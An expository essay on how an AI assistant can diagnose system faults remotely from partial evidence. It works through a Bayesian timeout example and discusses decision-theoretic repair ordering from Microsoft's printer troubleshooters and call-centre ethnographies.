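# Troubleshooting with an AI assistant that cannot see the whole system

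## The problem of diagnosing a system from a few log lines

Troubleshooting means finding out why a system has stopped working as it should and fixing it. A mechanic with the machine on the bench can open it, swap a part and watch what happens. With computer systems, the adviser often works remotely, with only a few lines of text and a description from the person who needs help. That adviser may now be an AI assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. IT support inside companies is a typical setting. *DQA* (Kapoor, Dundua and colleagues, 2026), which presents a support system from Amazon, describes users who report incomplete and ambiguous symptoms while the support agent gathers evidence piece by piece.

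*Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's handbook for engineers who run large computer systems, describes troubleshooting as a loop. An engineer receives a report of a problem, examines the system's records and measurements, and uses knowledge of how the system works to form hypotheses about the cause. The engineer then tests these hypotheses by comparing them with the system's observed behavior or by making a controlled change and observing the effect. The loop ends when the engineer finds the root cause, the fault whose repair removes the symptoms.

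Breese and Heckerman (1996) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* that the main objective of troubleshooting is to repair the device, and that tests and repairs both take time or money. Even a test that is certain to identify the fault can be a bad idea if a cheap repair would fix the device sooner.

Remote diagnosis is hard because the assistant sees only some evidence about the system's state, a condition called partial observability. The true state stays hidden, so decisions have to rest on imperfect beliefs about it (*Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, 2025). How much is hidden varies. At the "partial" level of *CTBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on faults in telecom networks, the command that would show the fault directly is unavailable or fails, so the agent has to work out the cause from indirect commands and check their results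 against each other.

### Why one symptom fits several causes

A timeout is an ambiguous symptom. It occurs when one program reaches the limit on how long it will wait for another, and it shows only that no answer came in time. The cause may be the limit itself, the network between the two programs, or something at the far end. AWS's *Troubleshoot issues connecting to your Amazon EC2 Linux instance*, a help page for people who rent servers from Amazon, lists several possible causes of the message "Connection timed out": the server's access rules, the routing table, a second set of access rules for the surrounding network, the firewall of the reader's own company, a missing public address, and the load on the server's processor.

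Timeouts also have varied causes inside the software, so the word "timeout" does little to narrow the search. Dai, He and colleagues examined 156 timeout bugs from 11 widely used server programs in *Understanding Real-World Timeout Problems in Cloud Server Systems*. They attributed 47% to a wrong or misused timeout value and 31% to a missing timeout, where a program waits forever. Another 12% came from bad handling after the timeout, such as too many retries. The rest came from unnecessary timeouts and clocks that had drifted apart. These bugs are from the public records of open-source projects, so the percentages do not transfer to a single incident on one company's server.

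### What logs, users and tests each leave out

A program's log records the events its programmers chose to record, and timeouts often don't appear in it. Of the 139 timeout bugs that Dai and colleagues classified by type of error message, 83 produced no message, 40 produced a correct one and 16 produced a misleading one. One of the misleading cases involved HDFS, a system that spreads files over many machines. A coordinating program allowed one minute for moving a block of data. When a move took longer, the program timed out and kept resending the request until the receiving machine reported "threads quota exceeded". An engineer who saw only that message would have looked for a shortage of threads, but the developers fixed the bug by raising the time limit to twenty minutes.

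Timeouts may be unusually silent faults, since a program with no time limit just hangs. *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) collected 772 configuration errors of many kinds from forums and support channels and found insufficient messages in 112 of them, about 15%. Too much log output also causes trouble. In *APEX-SWE* (2026), a set of software engineering tasks for AI models, those that requested all the logs at once often received a truncated result and carried on with incomplete data. The more successful models started with a broad query and narrowed it with filters. They also checked the developers' chat for what people suspected and the issue tracker for the behaviour the developers had originally intended, because the logs showed only what had failed.

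A user can say what a system was meant to do, which a log usually cannot show. Google asks that a problem report give the expected behaviour, the actual behaviour and, if possible, a way to reproduce it. But a user's account mixes observations with assumptions. Someone who says "the timeout is 30 seconds" may have read the value off the running system, or may have typed 30 into a file a year ago and assumed the unit was seconds. It may also be unclear which timeout they mean. The *Client Connection Defaults* page of the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, describes five: one for a single statement, one for a whole transaction, one for waiting on a lock and two for idle sessions. For similar reasons, Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, treat a user's unverified explanation as a candidate cause to investigate, not as evidence for that cause.

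Each test checks the system from one place at one moment, so it is less objective than it looks. In an example from Google's chapter, an application cannot reach its database, and the engineer suspects either the network or the database. A ping, a small message that asks another machine to reply, might rule out a network problem. But if a firewall accepts traffic only from the application's server, a ping from the engineer's workstation will fail even though one from the server would succeed. Some tests also change what they measure. For example, more detailed logging can make a slow system slower, and the engineer can no longer tell how much of the delay was there before.

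### A nightly job that times out

An invented example can be used to compare the assistant's options. A company runs a job every night that copies the day's sales into a database. One morning the job has failed, and the user pastes a log line that records a timeout "after 30", with no unit. The user adds that the timeout is 30 seconds. The numbers below are also invented, and chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

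Three hypotheses are on the table:

- Cause A: the software reads the setting in milliseconds, so the job gives up after three hundredths of a second. Correcting the setting takes 5 minutes.
- Cause B: a firewall blocks the job's traffic to the database. Changing the firewall rule takes 20 minutes.
- Cause C: the database is overloaded and does not answer in time. Relieving it takes 40 minutes.

Cause A has close counterparts in real software. According to PostgreSQL's manual, the database treats a statement timeout with no unit as milliseconds. According to the *Connections and Authentication* page of an older edition, it treats a number with no unit as seconds for the login time limit but as milliseconds for a network timeout. Liu and colleagues found misread settings common enough to count them among their four main types of configuration error.

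The example also assumes that exactly one of the three causes is at work. Breese and Heckerman make the same assumption because two components of a device are unlikely to fail at once. This simplifies real failures, which Google warns often need several factors together. A tight time limit on a slow database would be one such combination. But the assumption means that the three probabilities add up to 100%, so ruling out one cause shifts its share to the others.

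Before seeing the log line, the assistant assigns prior probabilities of 25% to a misread unit (cause A), 35% to a firewall block (B) and 40% to an overloaded database (C), perhaps based on experience with similar jobs. It then estimates how probable this particular line would be under each cause. A misread unit would nearly always produce it, so A gets 0.9. A firewall block would produce it about half the time, and otherwise some other error such as a refused connection, so B gets 0.5. An overloaded database more often leaves different traces, such as warnings about slow queries, so C gets 0.25.

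Bayes' rule combines the two sets of numbers. For cause A it reads:

P(A | line) = P(line | A) × P(A) ÷ P(line)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of cause A given the log line. P(line), the overall probability of seeing the line, is the sum of the products for all three causes, 0.225 + 0.175 + 0.100 = 0.5. Dividing each product by 0.5 gives the posteriors.

| Cause | Prior | Probability of the log line | Product | Posterior | Repair time |
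|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: setting read in milliseconds | 25% | 0.9 | 0.225 | 45% | 5 minutes |
| B: firewall block | 35% | 0.5 | 0.175 | 35% | 20 minutes |
| C: overloaded database | 40% | 0.25 | 0.100 | 20% | 40 minutes |

One line of text has moved cause A from least likely to most likely, and cause C from most likely to least. Even so, A is less than 50% likely to be the cause. The user's remark about 30 seconds has rightly not changed the probabilities. A user who believes the limit is 30 seconds would say so whichever of the three causes was the real one, so the remark multiplies every product by roughly the same factor, which cancels out.

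The result is only as reliable as the judgements behind it. If the assistant had assumed that a firewall block produces this line nine times in ten, B would have been more likely than A, at 49% against 35%.

### Four ways to reply

At this point the assistant can propose a fix, request a diagnostic, state the competing hypotheses or check that it and the user understand each other. Kapoor and colleagues give their system similar options, namely clarifying questions, investigative steps and proposed resolutions, and note that one message may combine several of them. The options still deserve separate discussion because they require different things from the user and help prevent different mistakes.

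A proposed fix for cause A could be:

> "Change the setting from 30 to 30s, so that the unit is explicit, and run the job again."

Trying the edit takes the user 5 minutes and, in the example, has a 45% chance of working. If it fails, the user has at least eliminated cause A, provided that the edit took effect. Proposing a fix can spare the user a series of questions about a fault that a small change would have cured, but it is riskier when the repair takes longer. Relieving the database would take 40 minutes and has only a 20% chance of helping. To account for such differences, Breese and Heckerman's rule for ordering fixes divides each fix's probability of success by its cost, which here is time.

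A diagnostic is a command, test or reading whose result changes the probabilities of the hypotheses. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting: Hardness of Approximation* (2013), a later paper on the mathematics of repair, separates such steps from repair actions: they leave the system as it was but may yield information, and they have a cost of their own. The assistant might write:

> "Could you log in to the server that runs the job, try to connect to the database's port, and tell me whether it succeeds?"

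If the connection opens, and the firewall has not changed since that night, cause B is ruled out. The remaining probabilities rescale to 69% for A and 31% for C. The test takes the user a few minutes and requires access to the right machine, which may mean finding a colleague who has it. But it guards against repairing the wrong part, such as spending 20 minutes on a firewall that wasn't blocking the connection. The request needs to specify the machine, because the same test from the user's laptop could fail for reasons unrelated to the job. Some diagnostics are much smaller. If the log has precise timestamps, they would show whether the attempt failed after 30 milliseconds or 30 seconds.

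An understanding check tests whether the user and the assistant mean the same thing by a setting, an instruction or a report:

> "You said the timeout is 30 seconds. Did you enter it as 30s or just 30?"

This question checks the meaning of an answer the assistant already has, whereas an ordinary clarifying question asks for facts or aims it lacks. The user only has to write a short reply, though an expert who did write the unit may be irritated. The check guards against a mistake that can go unnoticed through a long conversation, in which both sides say "30 seconds" while the software waits 30 milliseconds. A reply of "30 on its own" would not prove cause A, since some settings do read a bare number as seconds, but it would give the assistant a reason to look up how this one works. Models seem inclined to ask too little. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) reports that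 OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol asked nothing in 59 of the 62 simulated science tasks that it completed with full instructions but failed with corrupted ones.

The assistant can also lay out what it believes and leave the next step open:

> "Three causes fit this line, and I can't tell them apart yet. The software may be reading 30 as milliseconds (about 45%), a firewall may be blocking the job (about 35%), or the database may be overloaded (about 20%)."

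A list of possible causes takes only a moment to read, but it rules none of them out and leaves the user to choose among them, which they may be poorly placed to do. It helps most when the user knows something the assistant could not have thought to ask about, such as a colleague's change to the firewall the previous afternoon. The list also guards against settling too early on one explanation. Marozzo and Liò describe how a plausible initial diagnosis can anchor the reasoning that follows, so that later evidence gets less weight than it deserves.

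The percentages in such a list are useful only if the assistant is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If such an assistant gives a cause a 45% probability in each of a hundred cases, that cause is the correct one in about 45 of them.

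## Microsoft's printer troubleshooter and the cost of a question

In the mid-1990s, researchers at Microsoft worked out how to turn a list of causes with percentages into a repair plan, so that the user would know what to do first. The company shipped the result to help people whose printers would not print. In *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty*, Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse (1994) defined the task as finding the plan with the lowest expected cost, where a plan is a sequence of observations and repairs that ends with a working device. Earlier diagnostic programs had mostly gathered information until they could name a fault.

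The method starts from a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Each node represents a variable, such as whether the computer has a network connection. Arrows run from causes to effects, and a table at each node gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its direct causes' states. The simplified printing network in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* has nodes for the printer's output and for components that may be at fault, including the driver file, the cable and port hardware, and the network connection. When a user reports that nothing comes out, the software sets the output node to "abnormal" and calculates how probable a fault in each component has become. It uses Bayes' rule in the same way as the nightly job example, but with many more variables.

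### Trying fixes in the cheapest order

Suppose for now that the user only tries fixes, checks after each one whether the system works, and stops when it does. If p is the probability that a fix cures the fault and c is its cost, the expected cost of repair (ECR) is:

ECR = c₁ + (1 − p₁) × c₂ + (1 − p₁ − p₂) × c₃ + …

The user always tries the first fix, tries the second only if the first fails, and so on. For the nightly job, trying A, B and C in that order takes 5 + 0.55 × 20 + 0.20 × 40 = 24 minutes on average. The reverse order would take 58.25 minutes.

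A short argument gives the best order without comparing every possibility. Take any plan and swap two neighbouring fixes, i and j. The steps before them cost the same as before. So do the steps after them, because the user reaches those only if both i and j have failed. If q is the probability that everything before the pair has failed, the two orders cost:

i, then j: q × cᵢ + (q − pᵢ) × cⱼ

j, then i: q × cⱼ + (q − pⱼ) × cᵢ

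Subtracting one line from the other removes every term with q and shows that i should go first if pᵢ × cⱼ is greater than pⱼ × cᵢ, or equivalently if pᵢ/cᵢ is greater than pⱼ/cⱼ. Swapping two adjacent fixes therefore improves any plan where the one with the lower ratio comes first, so the plan with the lowest expected cost tries fixes in descending order of probability divided by cost. In the nightly job, the ratios are 9% per minute for A, 1.75% for B and 0.5% for C, and putting B before A would add 7.25 minutes.

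Heckerman and colleagues state three assumptions behind this rule: exactly one component is at fault, the cost of each repair does not depend on earlier steps, and between repairs the user observes only whether the device now works. The second assumption fails if two fixes need the same restart. The calculation for the nightly job also assumes that the right fix always works, but users sometimes carry out a repair incorrectly. The models in a later printer troubleshooter account for that possibility.

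Some components can be inspected before anyone repairs them. For these, the ratio uses only the inspection cost. Exactly one component is broken, so the repair cost is the same whatever order the user follows, and a better order can save only inspections of healthy components.

Kalagnanam and Henrion (1988) prove the rule in *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* and compare it with the habits of motorcycle mechanics. They asked three mechanics in what order they would check components for five common engine symptoms, how probable each fault was and how long each check took. One mechanic declined to give any rules. For the other two, reordering the checks by the ratio cut the expected time by an average of 14%. For poor idling, one mechanic's order took 50 minutes and the new order took 32, largely because he had put the most probable fault, an air leak,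 third.

This comparison used the mechanics' own numbers, so the ratio order was certain to do at least as well as theirs. It measured how much time the rule would save if those numbers were right, and nobody timed real repairs. The mechanic with the 50-minute order accepted the ratio order, but the other rejected it because he preferred to follow a causal path through the engine.

### When a question is worth its cost

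A diagnostic costs time now in the hope of saving more later. To price it, Heckerman and colleagues find the best repair order for each possible result and weight the expected costs by the probability of each result. They then add the cost of the observation. This gives the expected cost of observing first (ECO):

ECO = cost of observing + the sum, over all results, of P(result) × ECR given that result

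In the nightly job, suppose that testing the database's port takes 3 minutes and that the test fails only if a firewall is blocking the traffic. The test has a 35% chance of failing, in which case the user goes straight to the 20-minute firewall repair. It has a 65% chance of succeeding, which leaves causes A and C and an expected time of 17.31 minutes. The expected total is 3 + 0.35 × 20 + 0.65 × 17.31 = 21.25 minutes, or 2.75 less than without the test. The time saved depends heavily on which cause is the real one.

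| Real cause | Probability | Repairs only | Port test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: setting read in milliseconds | 45% | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| B: firewall block | 35% | 25 minutes | 23 minutes |
| C: overloaded database | 20% | 65 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Average | | 24 minutes | 21.25 minutes |

In the most likely case, the test wastes 3 minutes. When the firewall is the cause, the test saves only 2 minutes. Most of the benefit comes when the database is overloaded, because the user then avoids spending 20 minutes on the firewall.

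The value of information is how much an observation lowers the expected cost of repair, before subtracting the cost of the observation itself. For the port test it is 24 − 18.25 = 5.75 minutes, so the test is worth doing if it takes less time than that. If the user first had to spend ten minutes finding a colleague with access to the server, the assistant should not ask for the test. A question has no value if every possible answer would leave the repairs in the same order.

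Finding the best plan requires considering every way of combining repairs and observations. Heckerman and colleagues report that the decision tree for a device with five components and three possible observations has nearly 340,000 endpoints. They therefore look only one step ahead. Their software estimates the cost of asking each question by assuming that only repairs will follow. It recommends the first step of the plan with the lowest estimated cost, updates the probabilities with the result and starts again. This method can miss two questions that are useful only in combination.

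It can also ask too early, because it compares asking now with never asking. The user could instead try a fix first and run the test only if the fix fails. For the nightly job, trying A before the port test takes 5 + 0.55 × 3 + 0.35 × 20 + 0.20 × 40 = 21.65 minutes on average, slightly more than testing at once. But if the test took 4.5 minutes, trying A first would be faster, at about 22.5 minutes against 22.75. Quick fixes that are likely to work should often come before a question that takes moderately long to answer, even if the question is worth asking.

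*Decision theoretic troubleshooting of coherent systems* (Langseth and Jensen, 2003) compared strategies on nine models from a printer troubleshooter developed with Hewlett-Packard. Without questions, the expected cost was on average 59% above that of the best possible strategy. A now-or-never rule, which asked a question whenever asking it immediately had a lower expected cost than never asking it, reduced the excess to 21.5%. When the software also considered trying the most promising fix first and asking afterwards, the excess fell to 2.5%. In two of the nine models, the now-or-never rule was worse than asking nothing. One of them had an expected cost of 129 under the best strategy, 155 without questions and 206 under the now-or-never rule.

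The user can also call someone who is certain to solve the problem. Heckerman and colleagues treat this service call as a repair with a 100% chance of success, so its ratio is 1 divided by its cost. The user should call as soon as this ratio exceeds that of every remaining fix, with probabilities updated after each failed fix. Suppose a database administrator could fix any of the three causes of the nightly job's failure in 30 minutes, a ratio of 3.3% per minute. The user should still try A first. If that fails, the probability of a firewall block rises to 64%, so the firewall repair's ratio is 3.2% per minute, just below the administrator's. Calling the administrator at that point would take 30 minutes, while working through the other two repairs would take about 34.5 minutes on average.

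### Old evidence after a repair

A repair changes the system, so what the user reported earlier may no longer hold. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* gives the example of a printer icon that normally turns grey when the computer loses its network connection. Once the user has restored the connection, software that still used the report of a grey icon as a current observation would keep treating the network as a likely cause. The old report still provides some information, though, because the icon may have been stuck on grey all along, in which case it will stay grey.

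Breese and Heckerman handle this with two copies of the network, one for before the repair and one for after. The copies share whatever the repair leaves unchanged, which they call persistence. Here the shared part is the mechanism that links the connection to the icon. It may work properly, always show grey, always show normal, or swap the two.

As an invented example, suppose the connection is down 20% of the time, and the mechanism works in 90% of computers and is stuck on grey in the rest. The probability of a grey icon is 0.18 from a working mechanism with a lost connection plus 0.10 from a stuck icon, or 0.28 in total. If the icon is grey and the user restores the connection, the icon should return to normal with a probability of 0.18 ÷ 0.28, or 64%.

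The second copy roughly doubled the calculation time, so Heckerman and colleagues also offer a shortcut. After a repair, the software deletes every observation downstream of the repaired component and keeps the rest. In the nightly job, the timeout line is downstream of the setting. If the user changes 30 to 30s and the job fails again, the old line shows only how the job behaved under the old setting, and the assistant should ask for a new log. The port test result is still valid because the edit did not touch the firewall.

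The shortcut loses some evidence. The old line also favoured a firewall block over an overloaded database, and the edit changed neither of them. After the first fix fails, a firewall block has a 64% probability of being the cause with that evidence but 47% without it, at least until the new log arrives.

### Printing locally as an experiment

Expert troubleshooters often change a system's configuration, watch what happens and then change it back. If a document won't print over the network, the user can try to print it locally. If it prints, that rules out many problems with the computer itself, and if it doesn't, those problems become more likely. The calculation again relies on persistence, since it combines observations from both configurations and assumes that the components themselves didn't change in between.

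*Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* compares the expected time of three plans for fixing a printing problem. The best repair-only plan begins by checking that the network printer is on and online, and takes 13.62 minutes on average. Asking first where the printer is located raises the average to 13.71 minutes, so the question isn't quite worth asking. Printing locally takes 2 minutes to set up and undo. It has a 42% chance of working, which leaves an expected 7.07 minutes of repair, and a 58% chance of failing, which leaves 13.83. The expected total is 12.98 minutes, the shortest of the three.

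A similar experiment for the nightly job would be to run it by hand at a quiet time of day. If it succeeded without any other change, an overloaded database would become a much more likely cause.

Breese and Heckerman also ran the planner on simulated printing faults, with and without the option of changing the configuration. Getting the printer working took an average of 13.4 minutes with the option and 14.4 without it. They consider this saving modest but think it could add up over millions of printing incidents a year.

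In an earlier simulation, Heckerman and colleagues found a much larger difference, but against weaker competitors. They generated 1,000 cases of a car that would not start and recorded what three planners spent on each. Their own method averaged $154. A fixed order starting with the components cheapest to inspect averaged $298, and a random order averaged $457. A planner that knew the faults in advance would have spent $127. The two weaker planners never asked questions, so the results don't show how much of the saving came from a better repair order and how much from asking. The cases also came from the network the method used for planning, so its probabilities were exactly right.

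### Who supplies the probabilities

Microsoft released a printing troubleshooter with the Windows 95 Resource Kit, though without the configuration experiments. *Bayes net diagnostics in Windows 98*, a message from the group that wrote the underlying code, announced 15 more troubleshooters for printing, font and networking problems. Microsoft's product support group created all the models and supplied their probabilities.

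Building such models can be slow. *A Knowledge Acquisition Tool for Bayesian-Network Troubleshooters* (Skaanning, 2000) describes software for experts who know printers but not Bayesian networks. The experts can state probabilities in whichever direction they find natural, such as how often a faint page means low toner rather than how often low toner produces a faint page. According to Langseth and Jensen, a team of six or seven experts supplied the models for the Hewlett-Packard project, and the models for another printer later took one person-month to build and check.

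Experts can disagree sharply. Kalagnanam and Henrion's mechanics ranked the faults in different orders, perhaps because those at dealerships saw newer motorcycles than those in independent garages. But the repair order kept its advantage over the mechanics' rules even when the estimates were off by a factor of up to about 2.5. The plan for the nightly job also tolerates errors in the estimates. If a firewall block produced the log line nine times in ten, B would be the most probable cause, but A would still be the first fix to try because it takes only 5 minutes. The port test would still save time, reducing the expected time from 24.2 minutes to 21.6.

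Records of solved cases can correct the experts' estimates. *Decision-Theoretic Case-Based Reasoning* (Breese and Heckerman, 1994) describes a system that treats each estimate as a certain number of imaginary past cases and adds the real ones to them. Suppose an expert's estimate of 25% for a misread unit counts as 20 cases, 5 of which were misread units. If 15 of the next 30 solved cases turn out to be misread units, the new estimate is (5 + 15) ÷ (20 + 30) = 40%. When a new version of a product comes out, the system can discard old cases that may no longer be typical.

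A language model could supply the probabilities instead of the expert. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) prompted models such as GPT-4o for the probabilities in 80 published networks, from fields including medicine and engineering. Most of the models' estimates were closer to the published values than a uniform guess, which gives every state the same probability. Prompting a model for a number worked much better than using its internal probability for the next word, which did worse than random numbers.

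The estimates were most useful as a starting point for the kind of updating Breese and Heckerman used. GPT-4o's estimates combined with three data samples came closer to the published values than 30 samples alone. These models are now old, and they may have seen some of the networks in training. Beating a uniform guess is also a weak test for an assistant that tells a user there is a 45% chance of a misread unit.

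In *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, Hwang and Won (2026) had a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, propose the repair itself. They simulated 24 devices, each with two hidden rules that determined which operations would succeed. The model received six observations per rule and had to correct a faulty version of it. It got 16 of the 48 rules completely right. Acting as if every correction were right led to a total cost of 9,227 units over 1,536 tasks. Giving the model's correction half the weight, and spreading the other half over all rules that fitted the same observations, lowered the total to 9,030. Costs fell on eight devices, stayed the same on seven and rose on nine.

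The cost assigned to each test mattered more. At 0.25 units per test, testing reduced the total to 8,323. At 1 unit the total was 9,019, barely lower than with no tests, and at 4 units the software ran none. When Hwang and Won also counted the cost of resetting and preparing the device, testing no longer lowered the cost of isolated tasks. An assistant that counts the seconds a command takes to run, but not the time the user needs to get access to the machine, will make too many requests.

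### Several faults and unlisted causes

The single-fault assumption can lead to a wrong conclusion even when the repair order is sensible. Suppose the nightly job has both a setting with a misread unit and an overloaded database. The user corrects the setting, the job fails again, and the assistant concludes that the setting was never the problem. If the user then undoes the correction because it didn't seem to help, the job will still fail after the database load is reduced. Keeping a harmless fix in place until the system works avoids this.

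The best order can also change when a device may have several faults. Srinivas (1995), in *A polynomial algorithm for computing the optimal repair strategy in a system*, considered devices whose components fail independently and which work only if every component does. The best order is then ascending c × (1 − p)/p, where p is the component's probability of being broken, estimated before anyone knows whether the device works. This is nearly the same order as the single-fault rule gives when all the probabilities are small, but it can differ when a component is very likely to be broken. If one component has a 90% chance of being broken and takes 40 minutes to repair, and another has a 50% chance and takes 5 minutes, the single-fault rule puts the quick repair first. Srinivas's rule starts with the slow one, because the user will very probably have to do it anyway and it may be the only repair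 needed.

The Microsoft planner recalculates after every step instead of using this formula. It can therefore continue when a second fault remains, but its plan is not guaranteed to have the lowest cost. According to *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, the planner performed well in simulations with multiple faults.

Overlapping fixes cause a similar difficulty. Reseating a toner cartridge and replacing it can both cure a badly seated cartridge, so if one fails, the other is less likely to work. Finding the best order is then computationally hard in general. In simulations by Langseth and Jensen on three models, a more thorough search beat the ratio rule in 4% to 9% of runs, by an average of 4% to 5%, even though the rule's probabilities were updated after each failure.

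A fault missing from the model is harder to deal with, because updating can never give it any probability. The Microsoft networks therefore include a "leak" cause, which stands for all other faults and which only a service call can repair. Its probability grows as the listed fixes fail. Suppose the assistant in the nightly job reserves 10% for unlisted causes and scales A, B and C down to 40.5%, 31.5% and 18%. After the fixes for A and B have failed, the chance of an unlisted cause is 36%. If an administrator needs 60 minutes to cure any fault, calling at that point is slightly faster than trying to relieve the database first, which would take about 61 minutes on average. An assistant with no allowance for unlisted causes would by then give cause C a probability of 100% and tell the user to spend 40 minutes on the database.

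## A printer company's call centre and the user as the only sensor

The port test in the nightly job saves time only if the user runs it on the right machine and reports the result correctly, and a remote helper often can't check either. Telephone support staff had this problem long before AI assistants did, and several groups of researchers have sat in on calls and analysed recordings to study how they cope.

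Researchers from Xerox's European laboratory spent three weeks on an ethnographic study of a call centre that served a large printer manufacturer's customers across Europe, watching people do their ordinary work instead of setting them tasks (Castellani, Grasso and colleagues, 2008, *Designing Technology as an Embedded Resource for Troubleshooting*). The callers were usually printer users who knew little about how the machine worked. In an early account, Tolmie, O'Neill and colleagues (2004) explain that many manufacturers had to cut repair costs at the time and were leaving more of the repair work to customers.

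For legal reasons, the researchers could audio-record only the troubleshooters. They took notes on what the customers said, so the customers' words are not verbatim and some of their turns are missing. The transcripts are therefore better evidence of what troubleshooters asked than of what customers understood.

### A call about smudged prints

In *The Practical Indispensability of Articulation Work to Immediate and Remote Help-giving*, Crabtree, O'Neill and colleagues follow one call from the opening question to the decision to send an engineer. The customer complained of poor prints with "sort of smudges on them". The troubleshooter opened the knowledge base, a searchable collection of known problems and solutions, and chose the category for image quality. She asked whether the smudges appeared when printing, and the customer said yes. Then she asked about copying. The notes don't include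 the customer's answer, but the troubleshooter next said, "So you get it printing and copying", and narrowed the category to smears and smudges.

Her questions were meant to locate the fault. A copier scans a page and then prints it, so smudges only on copies would point to the scanner, while smudges on both copies and printouts would point to parts that both jobs use. She then asked whether the fault occurred with pages from the document feeder, pages laid on the glass, or both, and requested a test copy from the glass.

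In the same turn, she asked for "the image counts of your xerographic and your fuser modules". The xerographic module forms the image in toner, and the fuser melts the toner onto the paper. She explained that the counts show how many thousand copies each module has made, and that a module past its limit might be causing the smudges. After 48 seconds of silence, the customer asked, "Where do I find them?" She described the menus, and another 70 seconds passed while the customer went to look.

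The troubleshooter had explained what the counts were and why she wanted them, but not where to find them. She had also asked for two things at once, and the published transcript has no result for one of them, the test copy. The customer may have reported it in a turn that nobody transcribed, but an assistant that requests several readings in one message still risks getting only some of them back.

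When the customer returned with a number, the troubleshooter identified it as the fuser's count and wrote it down. She then explained how to reach the xerographic module, starting with the printer's front door, and had the customer try a possible fix there. It didn't work, and the call ended with a request for an engineer's visit.

Crabtree and colleagues compare this call with a conversation at a university library's help desk. Two students asked for "market intelligence", and the librarian started a title search on a screen that all three could see. One student immediately objected that it wasn't a book. The printer customer could not object in this way, because only the troubleshooter could see which category she had chosen. The customer could correct only what the troubleshooter said aloud, such as her summary about printing and copying. An assistant can give the user a similar chance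 to object by naming the causes it is considering.

Even with a shared screen, the librarian learned that the students wanted information about breweries only after walking with them to the reference shelves.

### Three gaps between the helper and the machine

Castellani and colleagues group the difficulties they saw into three gaps, which they call dislocations. They concede the division is somewhat arbitrary, but each gap has a close counterpart when an assistant works from pasted logs.

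The physical gap is that the fault is in one place and the help is in another. Troubleshooters knew only what they could hear and what the customer told them. To give directions, they mimed the actions, looked at pictures or walked over to a printer of the same model, since the call centre kept one of each. But that printer didn't have the customer's fault, and instructions still led to questions such as "which door?" and "left of what?". The customer's phone was also rarely near the printer, so some customers walked back and forth, some relayed instructions through a colleague, and others refused to troubleshoot.

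An assistant that reads pasted logs likewise sees only what the user provides. The text may not show which machine a command ran on or whether the user copied all the output.

The conceptual gap is between what users know and what they need to know to use the technical resources. Customers described symptoms ("chewing up the paper") or guessed at causes ("the rollers are stuck"). They included irrelevant details, such as how many pages they had copied, and left out relevant ones, such as the type of paper. Troubleshooters translated these accounts into the terms of the knowledge base, then put its solutions into ordinary language.

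In the nightly job, "check whether the port is open" could puzzle a user as much as the request for image counts did. A command to copy and run, with a description of what success and failure look like, is easier to follow. Users also choose which log lines to paste, and someone who can't read the log may pick the most alarming lines instead of the earliest ones.

Storing more solutions in a program doesn't by itself close this gap. *Expert systems in (inter)action* (Whalen and Vinkhuyzen, 2000) examines programs for diagnosing faults in document machines over the telephone. It criticises developers who try to put nearly all the necessary knowledge into the program and leave its user to enter data and retrieve answers. Staff at the European call centre did more than that, according to *Diagnosing machine problems on the phone* by O'Neill, Castellani and colleagues. Some used the knowledge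 base only to jog their memory, or opened it after the diagnosis to find the solution's code for their records.

The logical gap is that the help is not connected to the machine's history. A printer may have had the same fault before, or stand next to a radiator, but troubleshooters learned this only by chance, for instance when a customer mentioned that an engineer had come the previous week. Their records of earlier calls were brief and left out engineers' work on site. Since many people shared each printer, one user might repeat a fix that a colleague had already tried without success.

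A log of last night's failed run has similar omissions, and probably won't show whether someone upgraded the database last week or whether a colleague has already raised the time limit. Even a good history of the system that the helper supports may not reveal a fault that lies outside it. Poole, Edwards and Jarvis (2009), in *The Home Network as a Socio-Technical System*, analysed 21 calls to a maker of home network equipment, all from people adding a wireless router. In one 31-minute call, the problem was an outage at the caller's internet provider.

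The Xerox researchers designed tools to narrow the gaps. One put the knowledge base on the printer's screen. Another let customers call from the printer through a headset and showed both sides a live drawing of the machine, in which an opened door would appear open. In *Representations Can be Good Enough*, O'Neill, Castellani and colleagues recommend such a drawing over video, which they say introduces new problems. Some of the tools became working prototypes, while others remained early designs.

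When prototype tests put help on the printer's screen, people expected it to detect which doors were open and which accessories were fitted, although the content came from a web server elsewhere. An AI assistant inside a terminal window or a monitoring page may create the same expectation. Users who think it can see the firewall rules will not mention them, so the assistant should say early on what it can and can't see.

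### When a successful fix confirms the diagnosis

Castellani and colleagues found that diagnosis and repair often could not be separated. A problem had many possible causes, and often the only way to find the right one was to try fixes until one worked. O'Neill and colleagues give the example of paper jams, which can come from damp paper, a scrap stuck in the machine or a dirty sensor. If the printer works after the customer puts in new paper, the cause was probably damp paper.

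This fits the Microsoft planner's approach, in which every repair is also a test. But a system can start working again without anyone learning what was wrong. Only three of the 21 calls in Poole and colleagues' study ended with every device connected. In one of those three, the technician and the caller reinstalled the router without finding the cause of the unstable connection. The manufacturer chose the calls, so the success rate may not be typical.

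A fix can also appear to work when it addresses the wrong cause. Suppose the user changes the nightly job's setting from 30 to 30s and runs the job again at nine in the morning, and it succeeds. This rules out a firewall block, which would still be in place, but not an overloaded database, because the load may have gone by then. If the job would always succeed at that hour even when the database is the cause, the probabilities are the same as after a successful port test, and the database still has a 31% chance of being the cause. If it is, the job may time out again the next night. A successful run at the usual hour would be stronger evidence that the setting was the cause.

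### How helpers judge what callers report

Callers don't describe a fault only to inform the helper. Baker, Emmison and Firth analysed calls to a software company in *Calibrating for competence in calls to technical support*. According to Poole and colleagues' summary, callers began by justifying the call, to persuade the technician that the problem was real and substantial, and technicians matched their advice to how expert the caller seemed.

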